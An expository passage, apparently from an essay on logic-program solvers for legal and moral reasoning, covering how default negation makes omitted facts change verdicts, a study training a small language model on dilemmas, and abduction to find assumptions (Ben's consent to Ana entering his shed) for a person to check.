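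A solver guarantees that the verdict follows from the facts and rules, so that step doesn't need checking. In classical logic, true premises therefore give a true conclusion. Default negation weakens this guarantee, because the conclusion can also depend on which facts are missing from the program. If Ben gave Ana permission to enter his shed and the programmer omits that fact, the verdict will be false even if every remaining line is true.

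The guarantee is still valuable because the same program always gives the same verdict, and anyone who disagrees can look for the line responsible. But consistency is not evidence that a verdict is right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used their dilemmas to train a small language model to argue well by its own standards. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But the model also became slightly worse at choosing the correct moral of a fable, with its accuracy falling from 56.5% to 53.4%.

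Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a better use of a person's time. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. A logic program can do this by abduction. Given the second version of Ana's story and the goal that she did not wrong Ben, the engine could return a single assumption, that Ben consented to her entering the shed. Somebody could then ask him. He may not have an answer, since in May he was probably thinking about the ladder, not the shed.
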